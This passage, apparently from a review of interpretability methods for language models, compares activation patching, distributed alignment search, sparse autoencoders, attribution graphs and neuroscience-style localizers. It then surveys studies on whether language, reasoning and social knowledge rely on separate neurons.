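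Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy in part of the activation from a run on 5. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second. Copying the position along the diagonal between the first two units adds 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as in the run on 5, even though neither of these two units contributes to the output in normal use. The swap has this effect because it writes part of the difference in the disconnected first unit into the dormant second unit.

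An MLP block has plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, a block has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in the MLP neurons of layer 8, and another in the residual stream after that layer, on the task where the model completes a sentence with "Mary". Earlier work had found that this MLP hardly contributes to the task. The table gives the reduction in the logit difference, where 100% would leave the model undecided between the names:

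| Location | Whole activation | DAS direction | DAS direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared once the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output. They could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. For the residual-stream direction, they removed the part that the three main name-copying heads can't read, and the direction passed the test. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction those heads are most sensitive to.

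In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy network supports the objection about the definition. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. Whether a direction is dormant therefore depends partly on the chosen axes. They reply that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components. This reply is reasonable if the goal is to learn which component holds a concept, but it matters less if the goal is only to find a direction that controls the model's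 answer.

### How much of the effect belongs to the model

In the MLP example, one direction had a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this is common and explains when it happens. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together push the answer the opposite way.

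In the toy network, for example, replacing all three units raises the output by 4. Replacing only the illusory diagonal raises it by 4, and so does replacing only the third unit. Replacing the remaining perpendicular direction, along which the first unit rises as the second falls, lowers it by 4. These three effects sum to the total, 4 + 4 − 4 = 4.

The usual training objective favours parts with large effects because its loss keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable. At the last point before the output, swapping the whole activation must close the gap between the two inputs exactly. DAS directions overshot this gap in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where overshooting was possible, and the median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the gap, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the loss, to a squared error that is smallest when the swap closes the gap exactly,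 and the median effect came within 3% of the gap. A 2026 variant of DAS that matches the full next-word distribution of the other run also came close to closing the gap exactly.

In six small models, swapping the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At a verb in one film review, swapping the whole activation closed 9% of the gap, while swapping the DAS direction closed 86%. Much of the extra effect arose because the swap changed how strongly later tokens attended to that place.

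These results partly support Wu and colleagues, since training explains much of the excess. But testing on new examples doesn't remove it, as DAS still overshot in 223 of 224 cases on new RAVEL prompts. A better control is to report the effect of swapping the whole activation beside the effect of swapping the learned direction. A place may matter only in combination with another, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also swap each place together with one other part of the sentence and measure how much the place adds. At 4,300 places, swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination, but swapping the DAS direction did. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the gap. A map of "left" made with DAS alone could mark many such places as part of the mechanism.

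### Sparse autoencoders

DAS requires the researcher to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from ordinary text, and the researcher then looks for entries that match the concept. It computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1(h - b_2) + b_1\big) \qquad \hat h = W_2 f + b_2 \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

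where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_2$, written $d_i$ below, is its direction. The first part of the loss makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ resemble the activation $h$. The second keeps most features at or near zero, with $\lambda$ setting how strongly. The autoencoder that Huang and colleagues trained for RAVEL had 16,384 features for activations of 4,096 dimensions.

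Features have no labels, so researchers usually read the texts that activate them. Minimal pairs provide a more direct test. The attribution score from the previous section also works for a feature:

$$s_i = \big(f_i^{\text{orig}} - f_i^{\text{alt}}\big)\; d_i^{\top}\nabla_h D$$

Here $d_i^{\top}\nabla_h D$ estimates how much the logit difference rises per unit of the feature. As with neurons, a feature that is equally strong in both inputs scores zero.

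The reconstruction is never perfect, and the remainder, $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$, may contain part of the concept. It gets a score of its own:

$$\sum_i s_i + (\varepsilon_{\text{orig}} - \varepsilon_{\text{alt}})^{\top}\nabla_h D = (h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{alt}})^{\top}\nabla_h D$$

If the whole activation scores 5.0 and the features add up to 3.5, the remaining 1.5 comes from the reconstruction error, so the dictionary leaves 30% of the estimated effect unexplained. This can happen even when the average error on ordinary text is small, because the difference between "gives" and "gets" may be only a small part of the activation. A useful check is to run the model on the reconstructions and see whether it still answers both members of each pair correctly.

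### Circuits made of features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits from these features. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of small models, then used attribution scores on minimal pairs to select features and the connections between them. They kept the reconstruction errors as separate nodes, so the circuit still accounts for what the features miss. On subject–verb agreement, they needed far fewer features than neurons to reproduce a given share of the model's behaviour. A feature circuit is also easier to interpret, since a researcher can check whether a node responds to plural nouns in general or to one word.

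Researchers at Anthropic published a related method, attribution graphs, in 2025. They replace the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary whose features read the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. For a given prompt, the method adds the prediction errors back and fixes the attention patterns at their original values. This makes the influence of one feature on another linear, so the researchers can calculate it directly and draw the strongest paths to the answer.

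In their best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph leads from Dallas to features for Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, which swapping the final answer could not reveal. However, they reported that the graphs gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

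An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so locating a concept requires comparing the graphs of many pairs. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head moved information from "gives" rather than from another word. This may matter little in some tasks. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, swaps of whole activations kept 90% of their total effect when attention stayed fixed. But those tasks were largely grammatical, and a concept that depends on who does what to whom may rely more on changes in attention.

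### Evidence for and against sparse features

Successful interventions such as the one on Texas show that some features affect the answer as their labels suggest, but not that the dictionary divides up knowledge the way the model does. To test this, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of Llama 3 8B from different random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), they report that only about 30% of the features in a large dictionary were shared. A feature for "boss" that appears in one dictionary may therefore be missing from another. Repeating the search with several dictionaries would show whether the feature is stable.

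Sparse features have also not reliably beaten simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on sparse features and on ordinary activations. The features sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to the available methods brought no consistent improvement. A dictionary may therefore add little if a researcher already has labelled pairs for "left", though it remains useful for finding things that nobody thought to label.

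Some poor results may come from choosing the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that produce it in the output. They found that few features do both well. Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, worked much better when they chose features by their effect on the output. This supports scoring a feature by its effect on a pair's logit difference, since a feature that is active on texts about bosses may do little to make the model answer "boss".

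Zhang and McCoy (2026) offer some theoretical support for sparse features. They fitted their word-and-role account to model activations and derived the parts of a sparse autoencoder from it. This autoencoder performed about as well as one trained in the usual way, which suggests that sparse features can reflect real structure in the activations, at least for digit sequences and simple sentences whose structure the researchers knew in advance.

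### Swapping and alignment search on the same sentences

The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from grammar. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) applied activation patching and DAS to the same minimal pairs, mainly in Pythia 1B. It covered two phenomena across 15 constructions. The first is the link between a word such as "who" and the gap it leaves later in a sentence. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete, but "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs a word such as "her". The second is how words such as "any" and "ever" depend on an earlier word such as "no" or "only".

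For the gaps, patching showed that the model used the same three attention heads in all seven constructions. For "any" and "ever", the important components varied between constructions, although linguists have tried to explain all those constructions by a single principle. The components for a concept may vary too. "Boss" is one word in English, but a model could use different components for "gives orders", "hired" and "reports to".

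They trained DAS on 200 examples per construction and tested it on one set with the same vocabulary as the training data and another with different words and a different sentence template. Patching gave a consistent pattern on both sets, but the one-dimensional DAS direction did not generalise to the new words and template. Even on familiar vocabulary, DAS gave lower scores than patching for attention outputs, especially in early and middle layers, so a researcher using DAS alone would have placed more of the mechanism in late layers.

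Patching and DAS answer different questions, so this doesn't make patching a more accurate version of DAS. Patching copies a component's whole activation, so it has no direction to fit and can't overfit in the same way. DAS has to find one direction that works for every sentence. Its failure on new words could mean that it learned something specific to the training words, as Kumon and Yanaka suspect, or that the model needs more than one dimension. They got similar results with other learning rates and training lengths, but didn't try larger subspaces in this comparison.

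The choice of answer words also affects training. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reused the pairs with "ever", the models gave "ever" a median probability of only 0.3–0.6% before the swap. Reducing such a tiny probability hardly improves the usual DAS loss, so the training gave little weight to that half of the effect. A pair that contrasts "boss" with the rarer "subordinate" could cause the same problem in one direction of the swap. A researcher should therefore train on both directions.

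The test set should include new wordings as well as new names. A direction for "boss" trained on "gives orders" should also work on a sentence like "Ali hired Wei." If it fails, patching on the same sentences can help explain why. If different heads matter for the two wordings, that suggests the model handles them differently. If the same heads matter, the learned direction may be the problem, or the heads may carry different information in each case.

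When Kumon and Yanaka applied DAS to individual attention heads, its results agreed more closely with those from patching. It may therefore work better to find the important heads by patching first and then learn a direction within their outputs.

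## Selecting units by their average response to contrasting stimuli

A localizer selects the units that respond more strongly, on average, to one set of stimuli than to another. Unlike patching and DAS, it does not measure a component's effect on the model's answer. The method comes from brain imaging. To find regions that process faces, for example, neuroscientists show a person faces and other objects, then look for areas that are more active for the faces.

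In a language model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Write target stimuli that engage an ability, and control stimuli that resemble them but don't engage it.
2. Run the model on every stimulus and record each unit's activation, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
3. Calculate a t-statistic for each unit, which measures how reliably its activation differs between the two sets.
4. Keep the units with the highest values, usually the top 1%.

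In the studies below, a unit is one dimension of the residual stream after one layer, not an MLP neuron. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 dimensions each, or 131,072 units, so the top 1% contains 1,310 units.

The usual statistic is the one from Welch's t-test. For unit $i$, with $T$ for the target stimuli and $C$ for the controls,

$$t_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{T} - \bar a_i^{C}}{\sqrt{(s_i^{T})^2/n_T + (s_i^{C})^2/n_C}}$$

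where $\bar a$ is the unit's mean activation (often ignoring its sign), $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the number of stimuli. Here are two invented units with ten stimuli in each set:

| Unit | Mean, target | Mean, control | Standard deviation in each set | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.7 |

Q ranks higher despite its much smaller difference because its response hardly varies from one stimulus to the next. A drawback of keeping a fixed share of units is that it returns 1,310 units even if none responds to the ability. With ten stimuli in each set, about 1% of units would exceed a t of 2.55 by chance.

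### Response and effect

Localizers need no gradients, competing answers or token alignment. They can also find units that a minimal pair misses. For example, left/right pairs can't detect a neuron that is active whenever someone turns, but a localizer would find it if the target stimuli involved turning and the controls didn't.

However, a high t-value doesn't show that a unit affects the answer. In the attribution example, the neuron with the largest difference in activation had a gradient of zero, and a localizer could rank such a unit first.

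Selecting units by their average response could also miss the unit that determines the answer. Suppose the target stimuli are stories about where someone will look for an object. A unit has an activation of 2 when the person will look in the first place, 0 when they will look in the second, and 1 in all the control stories. If the two places are equally common, the unit's mean is 1 in both sets, so its t-value is zero. Researchers therefore have to ablate the selected units to find out whether they affect the model's answers.

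### Sentences and non-words

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied localizers from neuroscience to 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters, using ten models in each experiment. To find units for language, they compared units' average responses to 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They then set between 0.125% and 1% of the units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing three random sets of the same size.

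Zeroing 46 language units in Gemma-2B reduced its accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, from 81% to 56% (guessing gives 50%). Zeroing 46 random units left accuracy at 81%. After losing 1% of its units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

These units clearly matter, but the contrast used to select them is too broad to show much about what they do. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its input, so it fails at any task presented in words. Random units are also a weak comparison. Some dimensions of the residual stream have unusually large activations, and zeroing them could disrupt a model whatever they represent. A stricter comparison would use units with equally large activations but no preference for sentences.

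### Does a localizer generalise within a category?

A narrower contrast can test whether units found with one kind of sentence also respond to related kinds. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ran a separate localizer for each of BLiMP's 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Each localizer contrasted 1,000 grammatical sentences with their ungrammatical versions and selected the top 1% of units.

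They split each phenomenon's pairs in half and repeated the search on each half separately. The two sets of units overlapped by 63–95%, depending on the phenomenon. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to 1.03%, about what chance would give, so the units were not simply reacting to BLiMP's sentence templates.

Zeroing a phenomenon's units lowered accuracy on new pairs by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The average drop was 20.9 points in Gemma but only 0.8 in DeepSeek. Phenomena whose units responded more consistently did not show significantly larger drops.

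Kryvosheieva and colleagues then compared the units for different phenomena. These are some of the average overlaps, in percent:

| Category | With phenomena in the same category | With phenomena in other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 68.9 | 10.1 |
| Subject and verb ("the keys are") | 40.3 | 9.5 |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("Mary saw herself") | 23.1 | 7.8 |
| Words such as "who" and their gaps | 13.2 | 5.2 |
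| Irregular forms | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Quantifiers | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The first three categories are all types of agreement, and their units also overlapped with one another by 15–23%, compared with 6–8% for phenomena that don't involve agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models. By contrast, the units that a quantifier localizer finds using one type of sentence are mostly irrelevant to other types, although linguists group those types together.

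Another of their controls weakens the conclusion about agreement. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no rule. The units that responded to these substitutions overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, which is close to the lower end of the overlap between types of agreement and more than the overlap with other grammatical errors. Some of the agreement units may therefore respond to any unexpected noun or verb.

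Low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, either. Kumon and Yanaka's patching showed that the same attention heads were used in all their gap constructions, whereas the localizers gave an overlap of only 13% for gaps. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and components were different. The same heads could also write different information to the residual stream for each construction, and a localizer applied to the residual stream would then select different units.

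### Mixed results for reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units for two abilities beyond language. For demanding reasoning, they contrasted 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones. For theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, they contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about out-of-date photographs, maps or signs. Averaging the published scores over the ten models in each experiment gives these accuracies, in percent:

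| Test | Intact model | 1% selected units zeroed | 1% random units zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 82.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH, four choices) | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| False beliefs (ToMi) | 61.7 | 50.9 | 53.8 |
| True beliefs (ToMi) | 68.1 | 69.0 | 66.4 |

The evidence that the selected units are specialised is clear only for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues also report specialised units for reasoning in three models and for theory of mind in four. But in Qwen2.5-3B, ablating the selected units lowered false-belief accuracy from 82% to 77%, while ablating random units lowered it to 47%.

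Even a large drop in accuracy on false-belief stories can come from a shift in which answer the model favours. In these stories, someone moves an object, and the model must say where a character will look for it. The correct answer is the old place if the character missed the move (a false belief) and the new place if the character saw it (a true belief). Zeroing the theory-of-mind units in Phi-3.5-Mini reduced its accuracy on false beliefs from 51% to 18% but raised its accuracy on true beliefs from 86% to 98%. The model had evidently shifted towards always naming the new place. Zeroing random units caused almost the same shift.

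*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two contrasts more thoroughly, in 11 language models and five models that also handle images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. It used three theory-of-mind benchmarks and compared the selected units with 15 random sets per model and with the units that were least active during the task. Zeroing the top 1% of units did not reduce performance significantly more than zeroing either comparison group. On mathematics, zeroing the least active units reduced performance significantly more than zeroing the selected ones.

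Jamaa and colleagues also swapped the localizers. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units from the arithmetic localizer hurt performance more than ablating those from the theory-of-mind localizer, the opposite of what a double dissociation requires. Ten stories per set may be too few, and they recommend broader sets of stimuli. A comparison with random units alone wouldn't have revealed this problem, because units can matter more than random ones without being specific to beliefs.

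### Responding to people without inferring their beliefs

A localizer for theory of mind can easily select units that merely respond to people. In one false-belief story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In one control story, a printed bus schedule is out of date. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first has people in it. A unit that is active whenever a text mentions a person would get a high t-value without helping the model work out where Tom will look for his keys.

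These stories come from Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, who built larger localizers with better controls. GPT-5 wrote 1,400 stimuli based on materials from brain imaging studies, 100 for each of 14 conditions. They form four suites:

| What the target stimuli require | Control stimuli |
|---|---|
| Recognising false beliefs or unfulfilled desires | Outdated pictures or signs, descriptions of people, descriptions of objects, hidden mechanical causes |
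| Recognising deceit or irony | Literal or meaningless remarks |
| Explaining a player's decision in a money game | The same stories with a question about the outcome |
| Judging someone who knowingly harms another person | Decisions that accidentally harm the person who makes them |

The descriptions of people address the problem because they mention people but require no reasoning about their minds. The money games also control for events, since the target and control questions are about the same story. In one story, Nora wants to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about the offer, and the control question is how much money he will have. The people and events therefore can't explain a difference in activation, but a unit could still respond to the word "believes".

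Extra controls help only if the selection takes each of them into account. Tsvilodub and colleagues' simple method pools all the targets and all the controls. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 when a text mentions people and 0 otherwise, and only one of the four control sets mentions people. Its mean is 1 on the targets and 0.25 on the pooled controls, so it still gets a high score. Their conjunctive method compares every target set $T_j$ with every control set $C_k$ and keeps the lowest t-value:

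$$m_i = \min_{j,k}\; t_i(T_j, C_k)$$

The unit that responds to people would now score about zero, because it responds about equally to false-belief stories and descriptions of people. For both methods, the researchers kept only units with a statistically significant difference, up to 1% of the model's units.

The stricter method has not yet shown a clear benefit. For the belief suite, half of the units selected by each method were also selected by the other, and zeroing either set had similar effects. The conjunctive units were also less reproducible. They responded significantly to held-out stimuli in five to seven of ten tests, compared with at least eight for the simple method's units.

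### Functional integration

Tsvilodub and colleagues asked whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony or indirect requests. They use the term "functional integration" if the two abilities share a substantial part of their mechanisms, and "functional specialization" if they use different ones.

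Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of tasks was correlated (r = 0.68), but better models may just do better at both. The researchers therefore zeroed the localized units in 20 models and tested the models on both kinds of tasks, including the EWoK domains of social interactions and agent properties. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units that responded most similarly to target and control stimuli.

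Averaged over models and localizers, zeroing the localized units reduced accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics, by slightly more than zeroing the comparison units did. In the regression, the estimated drop for theory of mind was 0.25, which was 0.06 larger than the drop from zeroing the comparison units. For pragmatics, the estimated drop was 0.30, which was 0.07 larger. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from zeroing units of any kind.

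The results also don't show that the shared units are specific to social reasoning. The drop on pragmatics was not credibly larger than the drop on general language tests. Disabling the selected units clearly did more damage than disabling comparison units only for the belief and money-game localizers, and not for the deceit and irony localizer, which was the closest to pragmatics. For most localizers, the largest drop was on a test of entity tracking, in which the model must say what is in each of several boxes after a series of moves. Following Tom's keys from the bowl to the drawer requires the same skill, so the selected units may track objects rather than beliefs.

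Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for functional integration suggestive and recommend patching to find out what individual units do. A minimal pair could distinguish units that track objects from units that track beliefs. In one version, Mia moves the keys from the bowl to the drawer while Tom is out, and in the other she moves them while he watches. The keys end up in the drawer both times, but Tom should look in the bowl only in the first version. If swapping the localized units' activations between the two versions changes the model's prediction of where Tom will look, and swapping those of random sets of the same size doesn't, the localized units carry information about what Tom knows.

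## Whether different knowledge domains use different neurons

Localizers gave clear evidence of specialised units for language, but not for mathematics or beliefs. Two studies have compared which components contribute to a model's answers on different tasks. The first found that even language tasks share few components with one another. The second found four groups of tasks, each with largely its own top neurons.

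### Formal and functional tasks

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) starts from a distinction in cognitive science between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, such as matching a verb to its subject. Functional competence means using language for something else, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Many neuroscientists think the brain has a language network for the formal side. This network responds equally to grammar and word meaning, but not to arithmetic or to reasoning about other minds. Other neuroscientists dispute this. If language models are organised in the same way, circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with circuits for functional tasks.

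They chose five tasks of each kind:

| Formal | Functional |
|---|---|
| Match a verb to its subject | Complete a sentence with the right name |
| Choose "he" or "she" | Say which object is in a box |
| Choose "ever" or "never" | Recall the colour of an object |
| Name a category ("Roses are a type of") | Give a year later than a stated one |
| Form the plural or singular of a made-up noun | Name a country's capital |

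Hanna and colleagues scored the connections in Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, the method from their 2024 paper. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. These circuits contained an average of 0.71% of the connections for verb agreement and 3.00% for colours.

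They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. They also measured cross-task faithfulness, the fraction of the behaviour on one task that the other task's circuit recovers.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
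| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlaps provide little evidence of a formal network, because two formal tasks overlap only slightly more than a formal and a functional task do. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, which are nearly the same task. The tasks about names, boxes and colours, which all involve keeping track of a situation, had an average overlap of 0.27.

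The overlap between formal and functional circuits could be due to both kinds of task being written in English. To check, Hanna and colleagues added arithmetic in symbols and a task of repeating a random token. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones. Most of the connections shared by every circuit ran between MLP blocks, at all depths of the model. Leaving them out reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

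Cross-task faithfulness better supports the distinction between formal and functional tasks. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks formed one group with no functional tasks in it. The grouping was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or of single output dimensions. But a typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of the behaviour on another formal task, so the similarity is weak in absolute terms.

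Hanna and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, left out social reasoning because models of this size were generally poor at it. They also had no task about physical events. The study therefore can't show whether social and physical knowledge use different components.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues designed their battery to make finer distinctions. They took four domains from research on the brain, each linked to a different network, and assigned every task to one of them:

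- **Language** (8 tasks): mostly agreement, plus word categories and made-up nouns.
- **Formal reasoning** (20 tasks): nine on arithmetic, four on logic, and seven on computer code and algorithms. "Formal" here refers to mathematics and logic, not to the form of language.
- **Physical reasoning** (9 tasks): for example, whether things float, bounce, melt or fall over.
- **Social reasoning** (9 tasks): emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and norms.

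They caution that some of the assignments are hypotheses, because neuroscientists have not tested many of these tasks on people. Besides the two social tasks adapted from EWoK, one passage in the supplement lists a third, about whether Ali is helping or coercing Wei.

The six models were Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, OLMo-2-32B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Large-123B, all instruction-tuned. For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt and added up the scores over all minimal pairs. They kept the neurons with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1% of the model's total, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. For every pair of tasks, they calculated the Jaccard index between the two sets of neurons. The average was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different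 domains.

Two sets of 1,311 neurons with a Jaccard index of 12.9% share about 300 neurons, or 23% of each set. At 3.0%, they share about 76. Two random sets would share only one or two neurons. So a task shares only a minority of its top neurons with a typical task from the same domain, but tasks in different domains still share far more neurons than they would by chance.

Han and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four clusters based only on the overlaps. The clusters matched the paper's own domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. The pattern of overlaps was similar across all six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between them. The domains are not separate regions of the network, because the neurons for all four were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. Only language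 also had a substantial number in early layers.

### Ablating one task's neurons during another

To test whether these neurons affect the answers, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and ablated them while the model did a different one. Suppose the neurons come from the boss/subordinate task and the model is answering "Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel?" They give those neurons the activations they would have had if Ali had lost. If the answer changes from "joyful" to "sad", the boss/subordinate neurons also carry information that matters for emotions. They did this for all 2,070 combinations of two different tasks.

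Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not. The results differ a lot between domains (all figures in percent or percentage points):

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on the domain's tasks from its own neurons | Drop on other domains from its neurons | Drop on its tasks from other domains' neurons |
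|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The last two columns help check whether a domain appears separate only because it is hard to damage. Language neurons hardly affect other tasks, and other neurons hardly affect language tasks, even though language tasks are easy to damage with language neurons. This is a double dissociation between language and the other domains taken together.

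The evidence for separate neurons is much weaker for social reasoning, the domain that contains all the EWoK tasks, than for the other domains. Ablating its own neurons lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, but neither comparison with the other domains was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146). The test may have had little chance of finding an effect, because it compared the social domain with random groups of nine tasks, and many of those groups contain several formal reasoning tasks, which strongly affect one another. The overlap between social tasks was significant (p = 0.017).

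The 26-point average drop within a domain mostly reflects the formal reasoning tasks, which cover arithmetic, logic and code. This domain has 20 tasks, so it supplies 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs, and it also has the largest drop. If all four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19 points, which is still much larger than 2.5.

Some of the tasks are also near-duplicates. Eight of the arithmetic tasks differ only in whether they use addition or multiplication, two or three numbers, and digits or words. Three of the eight language tasks involve matching words like "these" to a noun. If these three overlapped by 50% with one another, they alone would contribute about 5 points of the 9.9% average for language. Han and colleagues report that tasks of different types within a domain, such as mathematics and code, also share more neurons than tasks from different domains. But the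 domain averages include both near-duplicate and dissimilar pairs, so they overstate how much dissimilar tasks overlap.

### How the result depends on the cutoff and the ablation

The choice of 0.1% is arbitrary, so the researchers repeated the analysis with other cutoffs. The overlaps below are averages over the six models, and the accuracy drops are for Qwen2.5-32B, with each domain counted equally:

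| Neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Drop within domains | Drop across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 1.4 | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The difference between domains is statistically significant in every row, but it shrinks steadily as the sets of neurons get larger. Han and colleagues conclude that the most specialised neurons are also the most important ones. They add that larger sets overlap more by chance. This effect is small, since two random sets of 5% of the neurons would have a Jaccard index of only 2.6%.

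The neurons outside the top 0.1% clearly matter as well, since ablating 1% instead of 0.1% raised the drop within domains from 18.3 to 29.0 points. So the model also depends on many neurons that overlap more between domains. The study doesn't run the sufficiency test described earlier, which would measure how much of a task the top 0.1% can perform alone. If they can perform only a small part, the top neurons could be separate for each domain even if most of the mechanism is shared.

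The type of ablation makes an even larger difference. The main experiments insert activations from the alternative input, which push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also replaced the activations with their average or with zero, which removes the neurons' information without adding misleading information. These are the drops within each domain, in percentage points:

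| Domain | Alternative input | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Removing one social task's top neurons lowered scores on other social tasks by less than 2 points. The drops in other domains were even smaller, between 0.3 and 1.3 points, so the neurons are still selective. These neurons can change an answer, but the model evidently does almost as well on other social tasks without them, either because other neurons hold the same information or because later layers compensate.

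Han and colleagues illustrate the dissociation by asking Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. After they set the top language neurons to zero, the model still gave the right physical explanation but made errors in grammar and word form. When they did the same to the physical reasoning neurons, its sentences were well formed but its conclusions were wrong. However, this example is only one question, and it used the top 5% of neurons, where the domains overlap most.

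### Could the wording explain the domains?

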